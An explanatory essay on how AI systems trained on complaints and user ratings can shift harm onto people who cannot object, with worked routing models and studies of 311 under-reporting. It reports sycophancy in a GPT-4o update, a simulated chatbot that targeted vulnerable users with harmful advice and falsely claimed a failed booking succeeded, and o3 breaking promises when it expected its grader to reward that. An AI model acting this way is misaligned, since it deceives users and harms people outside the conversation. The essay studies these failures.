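# Whether AI systems trained on human complaints shift harm onto people who cannot object

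## Complaints as a training signal, and the people they leave out

Many AI systems learn partly from what people object to. Chatbot companies pay workers to mark bad answers, put a thumbs-down button under each reply and adjust their models until the bad marks become rarer. Cities collect residents' reports of potholes and rats, and researchers train models on them to predict where the problems are. A complaint signal is any objection, low rating, thumbs-down or report that someone turns into a number and trains a system to reduce. These signals are cheap to collect, and a complaint usually means that something went wrong. But some people suffer harm and never complain, so training that rewards fewer complaints gives a system the same reward whether it helps people or shifts the harm onto those who stay quiet. Environmental researchers have argued for decades over a similar question, whether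 landfills and incinerators go to the places least able to fight them.

The problem appears on a small scale when someone describes a quarrel to a chatbot and asks who was right. The other person is not in the conversation and may never learn that it took place. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, who either imagined themselves in such a dispute or discussed a real one from their own lives. Some received flattering answers that took their side, and others received answers critical of what they had done. The flattered participants rated the answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return with similar questions, but they were less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical answer apologized or admitted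 fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

A company that looked only at its users' ratings would count the flattering chatbot as the better product, and the person who got no apology could not rate it. The experiments measured what participants wrote and intended, not how the other people fared, and nobody trained a model on the ratings. OpenAI, however, has trained a real product on user ratings. In April 2025 it released an update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, whose training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the reward that limited flattery. Tests with a small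 number of users before the launch had looked good.

### How a rating becomes a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people rank a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. They then use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

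The fitting step has a simple form. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did it for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For a conversation $x$, an annotator has chosen one reply, $y_c$, and rejected another, $y_r$. The reward model $r$ scores both, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

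The function $\sigma$ maps the difference between the scores to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the annotator prefers $y_c$. If both replies have the same score, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by two points, the estimate rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The only data the formula uses are the judgments of the people who compared the replies.

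The language model then writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The reward model scores far more outputs than any rater will read, and it does not penalize harms that the raters could not see or did not mind.

A system trained on complaints may also be trained on other signals, because developers often add several rewards together. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Meta's assistant in which helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and a third reward, for pleasing users, 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A safety reward can protect people who never rated anything, but only if someone thought of them when writing the safety guidelines.

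### Raters, users and residents

The people who give feedback differ in how much the harm affects them. Paid annotators judge outputs by someone else's instructions and normally live with none of the consequences. Users judge their own exchanges, so they know better whether a reply helped, but most give no feedback. Han and colleagues trained their third reward on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, and only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages got one. They still argue for using such reactions because annotators' priorities may differ from those of the people a chatbot serves. Nie and colleagues put annotators first because they found users' signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

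Anyone who trains on reactions must also decide how to treat users who don't react. For most of the user signals they tried, including a thumbs-down, Nie and colleagues trained a classifier on the label 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 if not. (They did not keep the thumbs-down version.) Under that coding, users who close the window without reacting get the same label whether the advice was good or bad. Han and colleagues had a related problem. Their heart-based reward model sometimes penalized proper refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing them, yet refusals often protect someone outside the conversation. They relied on the safety reward to correct this.

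Residents who report a pothole describe a physical condition, usually one they live with, that an official can inspect, so their reports can be checked against actual conditions. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) compared 9.6 million reports to New York's 311 service, which takes residents' complaints, with about a million city inspections from the same three years. They excluded inspections that a report had probably triggered, so that the inspectors' ratings would not reflect residents' reporting habits.

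### Harm is one quantity and complaint another

A group's expected number of complaints is its harm multiplied by its reporting rate, the number of complaints expected per unit of harm. A low count can therefore mean that the streets are good or that residents don't report problems, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Balachandar and colleagues trained one model on both reports and inspections in New York, and another on reports alone. The first model's predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the inspectors' ratings as the second's. Among neighborhoods in equal condition, richer ones reported more.

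The count can also overstate how widely a harm spreads. Planetizen's *Surprisingly Few People Make a Lot of Airport Noise Complaints* reports a finding from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, that three callers made 88% of one month's complaints against Los Angeles International Airport. Those three may well have suffered, but the noise also reached other households. Some complaints also go to the wrong airport. An airport manager in AviationPros' *Van Nuys Airport flight path change cuts noise for some* estimates that about a fifth of the noise complaints at Van Nuys, also in Los Angeles, concern aircraft from nearby Burbank.

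### The people who are missing

The simplest reason harmed people are missing from the training data is that nobody asks them. A company may hire raters in a few countries and sell its product in many more, and a pool of raters can leave out whole age groups or professions. These people could give their opinions if asked, so a wider sample would capture them.

A sample of users, however wide, leaves out non-users, the people whom an AI system affects but who do not operate it or give it feedback, such as the other party to a user's quarrel. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one person and found that other people become involved in several ways, including through what the user reveals about them, sensors in a shared room, and the assistant's own actions. This is partly due to design,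 because the standard chat format has a single role for human input and training on preferences commonly reduces all feedback to one number.

Some people notice a harm but do not know its cause. A job applicant who hears nothing back cannot tell whether a ranking program or a recruiter rejected the application. Users can be in the same position with their own chatbot. The participants whom Cheng and colleagues exposed to flattery often called the model objective, fair or honest, so they had no reason to rate it lower.

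Others cannot complain at all, or cannot do so in time. Small children cannot file a report, animals never will, and people not yet born will arrive after the decision has been made. They can still have an advocate, a person or body able to object effectively on their behalf. A child usually has a parent to do this, while a hen in an automated barn has at best a charity that does not know she exists.

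Even when people object, their objections may have no effect. If two out of ten annotators call an answer harmful, a majority vote records it as harmless, whereas a developer who kept the proportion would record 0.2. Coyne notes that developers must also decide whether to drop annotators who give too many unexpected responses. Doing so helps exclude careless raters, but it can also exclude a rater who notices a harm that the others miss.

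### Neglect, displacement, targeting and silencing

The number of complaints can fall in several ways that leave some people no better off, or worse off. *Neglect* means that harm to groups that complain goes down while harm to a quiet group stays the same. For example, a city that sent road crews wherever reports came from would repair the streets in vocal districts and leave the others broken. This case becomes borderline when the budget is fixed, because the crews may have stopped visiting a quiet district they used to serve. Its streets would then get worse than they otherwise would have, which goes beyond neglect.

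*Displacement* means that harm moves from a group that complains to one that does not. For example, an airport might train a routing program to minimize noise complaints, and the program might move departures from a district whose residents complain to one whose residents rarely do. Complaints would drop, but other people would get the noise. Actual flight paths seldom match this example. A residents' group told AviationPros that new routes at Van Nuys had moved noise to Studio City, a neighborhood already under Burbank's air traffic. Harm may have moved, but to people who complain and have an organization to represent them, so the case meets only half of the definition.

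*Targeting* means that a system detects who is unlikely to object and treats those people worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some users had backgrounds hinting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behavior in these users and to give the others sound advice. This fits the definition a little loosely, because these users rewarded the bad advice rather than just failing to object. The effect on training is the same, since the chatbot was not penalized for treating them badly.

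*Silencing* means that complaints fall because something persuades, deceives or discourages people, while the harm remains. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failed attempt and rated the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had gone through. This left users satisfied but without a ticket. At other times the chatbot questioned whether the trip was a good idea given the weather. That is harder to classify, because the user may have been talked out of a good holiday but has arguably lost nothing if they sincerely gave up the plan.

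Of these, only displacement and targeting shift harm in the strict sense that quiet people bear extra harm because they are quiet. Neglect leaves the quiet group no worse off than before, although the gap between it and its neighbors widens, and silencing leaves the harm with the person who already had it. The distinction is not about severity, since a false booking confirmation can harm someone more than a year of extra aircraft noise does.

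### Testing whether quietness is the cause

People who rarely complain may bear more harm for reasons that have nothing to do with complaints. Starting in 2006, US regulators introduced satellite-based procedures that let planes fly more direct and precise routes. Air traffic became more concentrated, and, according to MIT Sloan, some neighborhoods ended up under busier flight paths while others saw fewer planes. The procedures increased airspace capacity and saved fuel, but no program was minimizing complaints. Showing that a group is harmed because it rarely complains requires an experiment that holds the harm to the group fixed, changes only how likely the group is to complain, and tests whether the system then treats the group differently.

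Political scientists have run such an experiment on human officials. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese county governments and varied whether the citizen threatened collective action or threatened to report the county to its superiors. China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* gives response rates of 23% for the plain request, 31% with the threat of collective action and 30% with the threat to report upward. The threat to report upward is closer to a complaint, because collective action threatens officials with much more than a bad mark. Officials answered more often when ignoring the request was riskier for them, though an answer does not necessarily mean that the citizen got help.

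In *Agent Incentives* (2021), a variable carries a response incentive if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. Here, the variable would be a group's reporting rate. The analysis relies on a causal diagram and can get the incentives wrong if the diagram omits how the system's own conduct affects people's readiness to complain.

One could tell a language model in the prompt that the person often complains, or never does, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and answer accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which tests whether models do what they believe their grader (the automated process that scores them) will reward. They further trained two copies of one model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards honesty, and the second's that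 it rewards finishing the task. In a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, the first copy broke an explicit promise 9% of the time and the second 87%. The figures were 24% and 40% for an earlier version from the same run, so the dependence had grown during training. The same method could be used to study complaints, with documents about which groups complain.

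An experimenter can test for targeting by changing the signs that people are ready to complain and checking whether the finished system then treats them differently. This test can miss displacement, because training may have left behind a fixed rule, such as a permanent route over the quiet district, that doesn't respond to those signs. Detecting displacement requires retraining the system with different reporting rates. Retraining will also reveal neglect, since a district that began to phone in would get its roads mended. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to estimate how the quiet group would have fared if nobody had trained the system to reduce complaints. The group would have fared the same if it was neglected, and better if harm was displaced onto it. Detecting silencing requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on complaints, such as a street inspection or the airline's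 own records, because the system itself alters the readiness to complain that the experimenter is trying to set.

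## Why reducing complaints can move harm instead of reducing it

The argument that a system trained on complaints will shift harm onto quiet people has five premises:

1. The system's reward rises as complaints fall. This is false if complaints only tell an inspector where to look and the reward depends on what the inspector finds. It is also false of a model that merely predicts complaints, because that model earns nothing when they fall.
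2. The same amount of harm produces fewer complaints from some groups than from others. This is false if everyone affected has the same reporting rate, and fewer complaints would then always mean less harm.
3. The system has options that change who bears the harm. A program that controls only the speed of a factory's fans has none, since the neighbors are the same at every speed.
4. Training is strong enough to find those options. This is false if the system never tries them or if the developer stops early.
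5. Nothing else in the objective penalizes those options enough to outweigh the drop in complaints. A safety rule, a direct measurement of harm or simply the price of fuel could make this false.

If all five conditions hold, some harm will move toward people who complain less. How much moves, and whether total harm increases, depends on the numbers.

### Two routes for a depot's trucks

Suppose a depot runs 100 truck trips a day through district A or district B. A trip causes 1 unit of harm in A and 1.5 units in B, where the houses are closer to the road. Residents of A make 0.20 complaints per unit of harm, and residents of B make 0.05. A routing program learns to minimize complaints.

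| Route | Complaints | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every trip through A | 20 | 100 |
| Every trip through B | 7.5 | 150 |

The program sends every trip through B. Complaints fall by more than 60%, but total harm is 50% greater than it would be in A, and B's residents bear all of it.

To see how far this can go, write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the harm one trip does in each district and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the reporting rates. A trip through B then produces $r_B h_B$ complaints and a trip through A produces $r_A h_A$, so minimizing complaints favors B whenever

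$$r_B h_B < r_A h_A, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{h_B}{h_A} < \frac{r_A}{r_B}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.20/0.05, or 4, so the trucks go through B as long as a trip there does less than four times as much harm as in A. At 3.9 units of harm per trip, B would produce 19.5 complaints, and the total harm would be 390 units instead of 100.

If a trip did less harm in B than in A, say 0.8 units, the program would also choose B, but so would anyone who wanted to minimize harm. Reducing complaints conflicts with reducing harm only when a trip does between one and four times as much harm in B as in A. Truck traffic in a district that rarely complains is therefore weak evidence that the lack of complaints brought the trucks there.

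The ratio of the highest reporting rate, $r_{\max}$, to the lowest, $r_{\min}$, also limits how much harm can increase when a plan minimizes complaints instead of harm. Let $H_c$ be the total harm under the plan with the fewest complaints and $H_h$ the total under the plan with the least harm. With any number of districts, the first plan produces at least $r_{\min} H_c$ complaints and the second at most $r_{\max} H_h$. Since the first plan has no more complaints than the second, $H_c$ can be at most $r_{\max}/r_{\min}$ times $H_h$. If the people in some district never complain, $r_{\min}$ is zero and this limit no longer applies.

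The complaint total is a weighted sum of harms, with the reporting rates as weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines social welfare as a weighted sum of individuals' welfare, but there a planner sets the weights deliberately. At the depot, a unit of harm in A counts four times as much as a unit in B, though nobody decided that it should.

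This example assumes that reporting rates stay fixed, but the trucks might lead B's residents to organize and complain more often. If their reporting rate rose above about 0.133, the route through B would produce more than 20 complaints, and a program still in training would send the trucks back to A.

### Harm that grows faster than traffic

The result is all or nothing because of the assumption that the hundredth truck does as much harm as the first, which is often unrealistic. People can cross a road that carries a few trucks a day, but a constant stream of trucks keeps people on one side from reaching the other.

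Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of traffic. With $x_A$ trips through A and $x_B$ through B, let the harm be $x_A^2/100$ in A and $1.5\,x_B^2/100$ in B. (Dividing by 100 keeps the totals at 100 and 150 units when one district takes every trip.) The least harmful split is the one at which moving one more trip either way changes nothing, to first order:

$$2x_A = 3x_B, \qquad x_A + x_B = 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_A = 60,\; x_B = 40.$$

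To minimize complaints, multiply each district's harm by its reporting rate before comparing them:

$$0.20 \cdot 2x_A = 0.05 \cdot 3x_B \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_A \approx 27,\; x_B \approx 73.$$

| Split between A and B | Harm in A | Harm in B | Total harm | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 60 and 40 (least harm) | 36 | 24 | 60 | 8.4 |
| 27 and 73 (fewest complaints) | 7.4 | 79.3 | 86.8 | 5.5 |

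A now keeps about a quarter of the trucks, because each extra trip through B does more harm than the one before, and eventually even B's residents complain enough to stop the transfer. Total harm is still about 45% above the minimum, and B bears more than three times the harm it would under the least harmful split. When the transfer stops, one more trip does four times as much harm in B as in A, the same factor as before.

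If the depot starts with every truck in A, moving the first 40 trips out reduces both complaints and harm. Moving the next 33 still reduces complaints but increases harm. Someone who checked the program halfway would find that complaints and harm had fallen together.

The same pattern appears elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a high reward as a sign of real quality early in training, before the two diverge. In a small worked example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), increasingly strong optimization of a flawed score first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40.

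Small differences in reporting do little damage in the quadratic case. If A's residents were only twice as ready to complain as B's, minimizing complaints would leave total harm 12% above the minimum, and if they were 10% readier, about 0.2%. This agrees with a more general result in *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how outsiders can resist the harmful effects of optimization. *POTs* shows that, for a class of strictly concave benefit functions, the loss from a company slightly misjudging the benefit to society grows roughly with the square of the error. In the linear case, however, minimizing complaints sends every truck through B once A's residents are more than 1.5 times as ready to complain as B's.

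### Attributes missing from the objective

The depot is one case of a more general problem, which *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes with a mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, each expressed as a number, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the function $C$ increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives a robot an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

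One example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer includes only the first two in the objective because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, the total value to the designer rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually drops below its starting level, no matter which two of the four attributes the objective includes.

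Their first theorem shows that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective. That would raise its score, so the state was not final.

That need not be a disaster, since an omitted attribute might matter little, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it is one. For every level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a change that goes far enough in any direction ends in a state that is either infeasible or bad. If this condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually takes the person's utility to $u$ or below, for any $u$, provided that some omitted attribute can fall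 far enough. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee. Under some further assumptions, the condition holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources spent on it brings less than the last.

The depot fits the first theorem if B's residents never complain. Their welfare is then missing from the objective, so every truck goes through B, even in the quadratic version. B's residents end up as badly off as the depot can make them, but still far from the worst life possible, because the depot has only 100 trips to send.

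### When the missing attributes are people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one person's values and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of their model, Neth points out that the attributes can also represent the well-being of different people. The mathematics stays the same, but the assumptions become harder to accept.

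The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that cost rises with every attribute. Applied to people, this means that making anyone worse off always frees something the system can use for the people it counts. That is true of the trucks, because they have to go somewhere. It is not true of someone in a distant town, whose misery would do nothing for A, or of a nurse who lives in B and works at A's hospital, since A's patients would suffer if the nurse fell ill. A complaint-trained system therefore puts at risk the silent people whose losses can help those who complain, but the theorem does not imply that it will ruin everyone who is silent.

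Moving harm onto someone who doesn't complain can lower or raise total welfare, as one of Neth's examples shows. Two quantities, $x$ and $y$, cannot go below zero and must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the true value is their sum. Neth calls them happiness and beauty, but they could equally be the welfare of two people, only the first of whom complains. A system that maximizes $x$ alone ends near $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$, which leaves the second person with nothing. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both people started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2.

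Neth uses the example to argue that the second theorem is too weak to explain actual failures, because the lower bound may prevent a loss in total value. When the losses fall on people, this is little comfort, because the lower bound protects the total at the point where the second person has nothing left to lose. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any view on which things can only get so bad.

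Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimization eventually leaves things worse than they were. If the attribute is someone's welfare, however, Actual Balance is a moral claim. Someone who simply adds up welfare would reject it when both people start at 2, because the total improves. Someone who thinks that no benefit to one person can justify reducing another's welfare to nothing would accept it. The model therefore supports a firmer conclusion about what happens to the uncounted person than about whether the world as a whole gets worse. Both conclusions concern the long run, as Neth stresses, and the model does not show how soon the damage comes.

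Most quiet groups do complain sometimes, so neither theorem applies to them. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cover this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, where they consider an agent whose objective includes every attribute that people care about but trades them off differently from how people do. Such an agent ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one attribute can increase only if another decreases. They prove that some objective of this kind leads to a bad outcome exactly when the frontier contains a bad point. At the depot, every division of the 100 trips lies on the frontier, since A gains only if B loses. Sending every truck through B is the worst division, and in the linear version it also produces the fewest complaints.

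The theorem proves that bad objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues note that it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one. With complaints, researchers can try to find out by measuring the reporting rates, which determine how the trade-offs go wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person can avoid the loss by revising the objective as the world changes, provided the robot moves slowly enough and wastes nothing. But the person in their model sees the whole state of the world at each step. A depot manager who learns about the districts from the complaint log would see complaints fall from 20 to 7.5 and find no reason to revise the objective.

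### When harm stays where it is

Some harm cannot move. A plant with a single chimney affects the same neighbors whatever the program does, so the only way to reduce their complaints honestly is to reduce the smoke. The quiet neighbors benefit along with the loud ones. (The program might still find a dishonest way, for example by making the complaint form harder to use. That would be silencing.)

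Other fixes help everyone at once. If the depot bought trucks that did half as much harm, complaints would fall on either route. But a program that minimized complaints could still shift harm onto B. Suppose the depot can either buy new trucks or reroute the old ones, but not both. New trucks through A would produce 10 complaints and 50 units of harm, while old trucks through B would produce 7.5 complaints and 150 units of harm. The program would select the old trucks, which do three times the harm. It would select the new trucks only if they removed more than 62.5% of the original harm in A. If the depot could do both, the program would send the new trucks through B. Total harm would fall from 100 units to 75, but all of it would move from A to B.

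Harm also tends to stay where it is when the people who complain would still share it if it moved. Some of A's residents might work in B and complain about a truck there as readily as they would at home. If they bear more than about 56% of the harm done in B, the route through B produces more complaints than the route through A, so the trucks stay in A. This condition is hard to meet, partly because the people must also know what to complain about. Kulynych and colleagues cite evidence that heavy use of traffic apps such as Waze can worsen congestion for all drivers. The apps' users are among those drivers, but when stuck in a jam they may well blame the traffic rather than the app.

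Other terms in the objective can also protect a quiet group, even by accident. If a trip through B used extra fuel that the depot counted as an eighth of a complaint, the advantage of B would disappear. A deliberate penalty on harm would also work. If the depot measured harm directly and counted each unit, in either district, as a quarter of a complaint in addition to the actual complaints, the two routes would score equally. Any heavier penalty would keep the trucks in A.

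Companies often have no such penalty. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) defines an externality as an effect on third parties that does not appear in the objective, and leaves the designer to identify those people and quantify the effects on them. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve people's well-being, describes nearly every commercial AI training loop as centered on the individual user, with effects on the population left to later audits. That is a broad generalization, and the safety rewards developers add to user ratings are a partial exception.

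Online platforms offer many opportunities to shift burdens from one group to another. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a policy that lowers the risk to buyers while raising sellers' compliance costs. Sellers can complain about this, and such a shift becomes hard to notice only when the group that bears the burden cannot.

### Selection is enough

This can happen even if the program has no goal involving B's residents and does not represent the fact that they rarely complain. Suppose a manager who knows nothing about the districts draws up five routing plans by tossing a coin for each, heads for A and tails for B. The manager tries them all and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. The chance of ending up with B is about 97%, since only five heads in a row would prevent it.

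Reinforcement learning does something similar by degrees. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a common form of RLHF, which penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, tilts the original model exponentially toward outputs with a higher reward. Cross and colleagues use the same kind of formula as one example of an optimizer. If an option $x$ had probability $p(x)$ before training and earns a reward $g(x)$, its probability afterwards is

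$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}},$$

where $k$ is the strength of the optimization. Let the reward for a trip be minus the number of complaints it produces, which is −0.20 in A and −0.075 in B. If the program began by using the two routes equally, it would send 53% of trips through B at $k = 1$, 78% at $k = 10$ and 99% at $k = 40$. If it had begun by using B only 1% of the time, the figures at $k = 10$ and $k = 40$ would be 3% and 60%. An option that the program never tried would stay at zero however strong the training became. So the fourth premise depends both on how hard developers train a system and on what it was already inclined to try.

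*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) also concludes that, in AI training generally, optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause a failure without deliberate deception. A system must detect who is unlikely to object in order to target them, but harm can shift onto them without that detection, so finding no sign of scheming is little reassurance.

*What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could go wrong by pursuing what is easy to measure, predicts that law enforcement "will drive down complaints" as part of that process. People respond to complaints in much the same way. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes by members of an anti-gang squad, the Los Angeles Police Department began to investigate every complaint against an officer. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) found that arrests per crime had fallen 40% by 2002. The title is the officers' own name for what they were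 doing. In late 2002 the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, and by 2006 the arrest rate had returned to its original level. The rate at the county sheriff's department, which polices neighboring areas, hardly changed over the same period.

Prendergast attributes the fall to a difference in who could complain. A suspect knows when an officer has used force, whereas a burglary victim can seldom tell whether the police seriously tried to solve the crime. Officers could therefore avoid complaints by leaving suspects alone, which harmed victims. Narcotics arrests fell by 44% in three years, and these crimes usually have no victim to object if the police do nothing. Arrests for the main category of crimes with victims fell by 29% in four years. The officers were protecting their careers, and Prendergast's explanation does not require them to have wished victims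 any harm.

Fewer arrests are not always a loss, since some of the earlier ones may have depended on excessive force. The evidence on crime is weaker. Although homicides rose by 49% in the department's territory between 1998 and 2002 and stayed level in the sheriff's, the two areas were already on different trends.

In Prendergast's formal model, an officer decides whether to pursue a suspect and whether to use excessive force, and either the suspect or the crime victim may complain. If victims have enough influence, giving suspects more influence deters force and the officer still does the job, at least up to a point. If victims have little influence, the same change makes the officer stop pursuing suspects. Available records suggest that victims in Los Angeles had very little influence. In the first quarter of 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, and only 9 of them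 concerned a failure to investigate properly.

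## Whether people complain in proportion to the harm they suffer

In the first four hours or so after Hurricane Ida reached New York in September 2021, residents reported flooded streets in 177 of 2,221 census tracts, areas of a few thousand people each. Streets in the other tracts may have been dry, or they may have flooded without anyone calling 311. The complaint record is the same in both cases, which makes it hard to test the argument's second premise, that some groups complain less than others about the same harm.

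Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used reports from neighboring census tracts to estimate where floods went unreported. Floods cross tract borders, so a tract with no reports probably flooded if all its neighbors reported flooding, and probably did not if they had no reports either. In their model, adjacent tracts tend to flood or stay dry together, and the chance that someone reports a flood in a tract depends on who lives there. Across several storms, reporting rates were higher in tracts with more residents, more white residents and more owner-occupied homes. The method suits floods better than problems confined to a single street.

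### Estimating reporting rates from repeated reports

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses records that cities already keep to distinguish places with few problems from places where people report few of them. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch is there. Any further reports before the city deals with it indicate how readily people in that place report problems.

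In their model, problems appear at a rate $\Lambda$, and each lasts for a time $T$. While a problem lasts, reports arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day (a Poisson process), so the mean wait for the first report is $1/\lambda$ days if nobody fixes the problem sooner. The rate at which the city learns of separate problems is then

$$\Lambda' = \Lambda\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda T}\big]\right).$$

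The number of reported problems gives only $\Lambda'$, which depends on both rates, but repeated reports make it possible to estimate $\lambda$ separately. For each problem $i$, start a clock at the first report, $s_i$. Stop it at $e_i$, when an inspector comes, the department issues a work order or 100 days have passed, and count the further reports, $M_i$. The simplest estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}.$$

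Suppose the city hears of 10 problems in an eastern district and 10 in a western one, and the clocks in each district run for 200 days in total. If 20 further reports come from the east and 5 from the west, the estimated reporting rates are 0.1 and 0.025 a day. If the city is equally likely to fix a problem on any day, and problems last 20 days on average, residents would report two thirds of the problems in the east but only one third in the west. The east would therefore have had about 15 problems and the west about 30, although the city heard of 10 in each.

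The method works only if the analyst ends the observation period at a suitable point. The period may end with an inspection that came sooner because five people had called, but it must not end at the last call, since that leaves out the time afterward when nobody called. In simulations with a true rate of 2, Liu and colleagues got estimates between 2.00 and 2.04 when they ended the period correctly and above 8.5 when they ended it at the last call.

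They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New York's parks department received between mid-2017 and mid-2020, and to 949,352 requests about streets, lights and water in Chicago. In New York they dropped requests that nobody had inspected, because the department marks duplicates only after an inspection. They also removed repeat calls by the same person where they could identify them, which left 81,638 incidents. They then regressed the logarithm of $\lambda$ on the type of problem, the inspector's findings and the neighborhood. They allowed for incidents that can draw only one report, such as a private request to prune a tree, and estimated their share at 66%.

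### Differences between neighborhoods

The estimated wait for a first report of the most dangerous hazards was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical root or sidewalk problem, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The gaps were wider between individual census tracts, with a reporting rate about three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

The next table shows the change in the reporting rate associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each neighborhood trait. Liu and colleagues estimated this association separately for each trait, controlling for the characteristics of the incident.

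| Neighborhood trait | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +8% | +7% |
| Income per person | +5% | −5% |
| Share with a college degree | +4% | −5% |
| Share of white residents | +6% | 0% |
| Share of Black residents | −4% | −2% |
| Share of Hispanic residents | +3% | +7% |

In New York, richer, whiter and more educated neighborhoods reported faster. In Chicago, income and education had the opposite association, and the white share had none. Even in New York, the link with education depended on which other factors were included. When Liu and colleagues analyzed income, race, age, renting and education together, neighborhoods with a higher share of graduates reported more slowly, and when density was added, education had no clear association with reporting speed. In both cities' separate estimates, only density and the share of Black residents fit the expectation that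 crowded places report more and disadvantaged ones less. People can also press officials without filing anything. Liu and colleagues cite research from India in which marginalized communities tended to use formal channels while dominant groups used informal ones.

The size of these differences matters as much as their direction. In the depot example, where harm grows with the square of traffic, a reporting rate 6% higher in A would leave total harm less than 0.1% above the minimum, while a threefold difference would leave it about 30% above. Differences as large as the one between downtown Manhattan and Queens could therefore add substantial harm, but a single demographic trait accounts for little added harm.

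The size of Manhattan's lead depends on the statistical model. Its reporting rate is about twice that of Queens if the model allows for incidents that can draw only one report, but just 3% higher without that allowance. Liu and colleagues prefer the model with the allowance because it better reproduces how many incidents get no second report. They also tested their estimates on Tropical Storm Isaias, which brought down trees across New York on a known date in August 2020. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88. It was only 0.20 for single incidents, so the estimates are much more accurate for groups.

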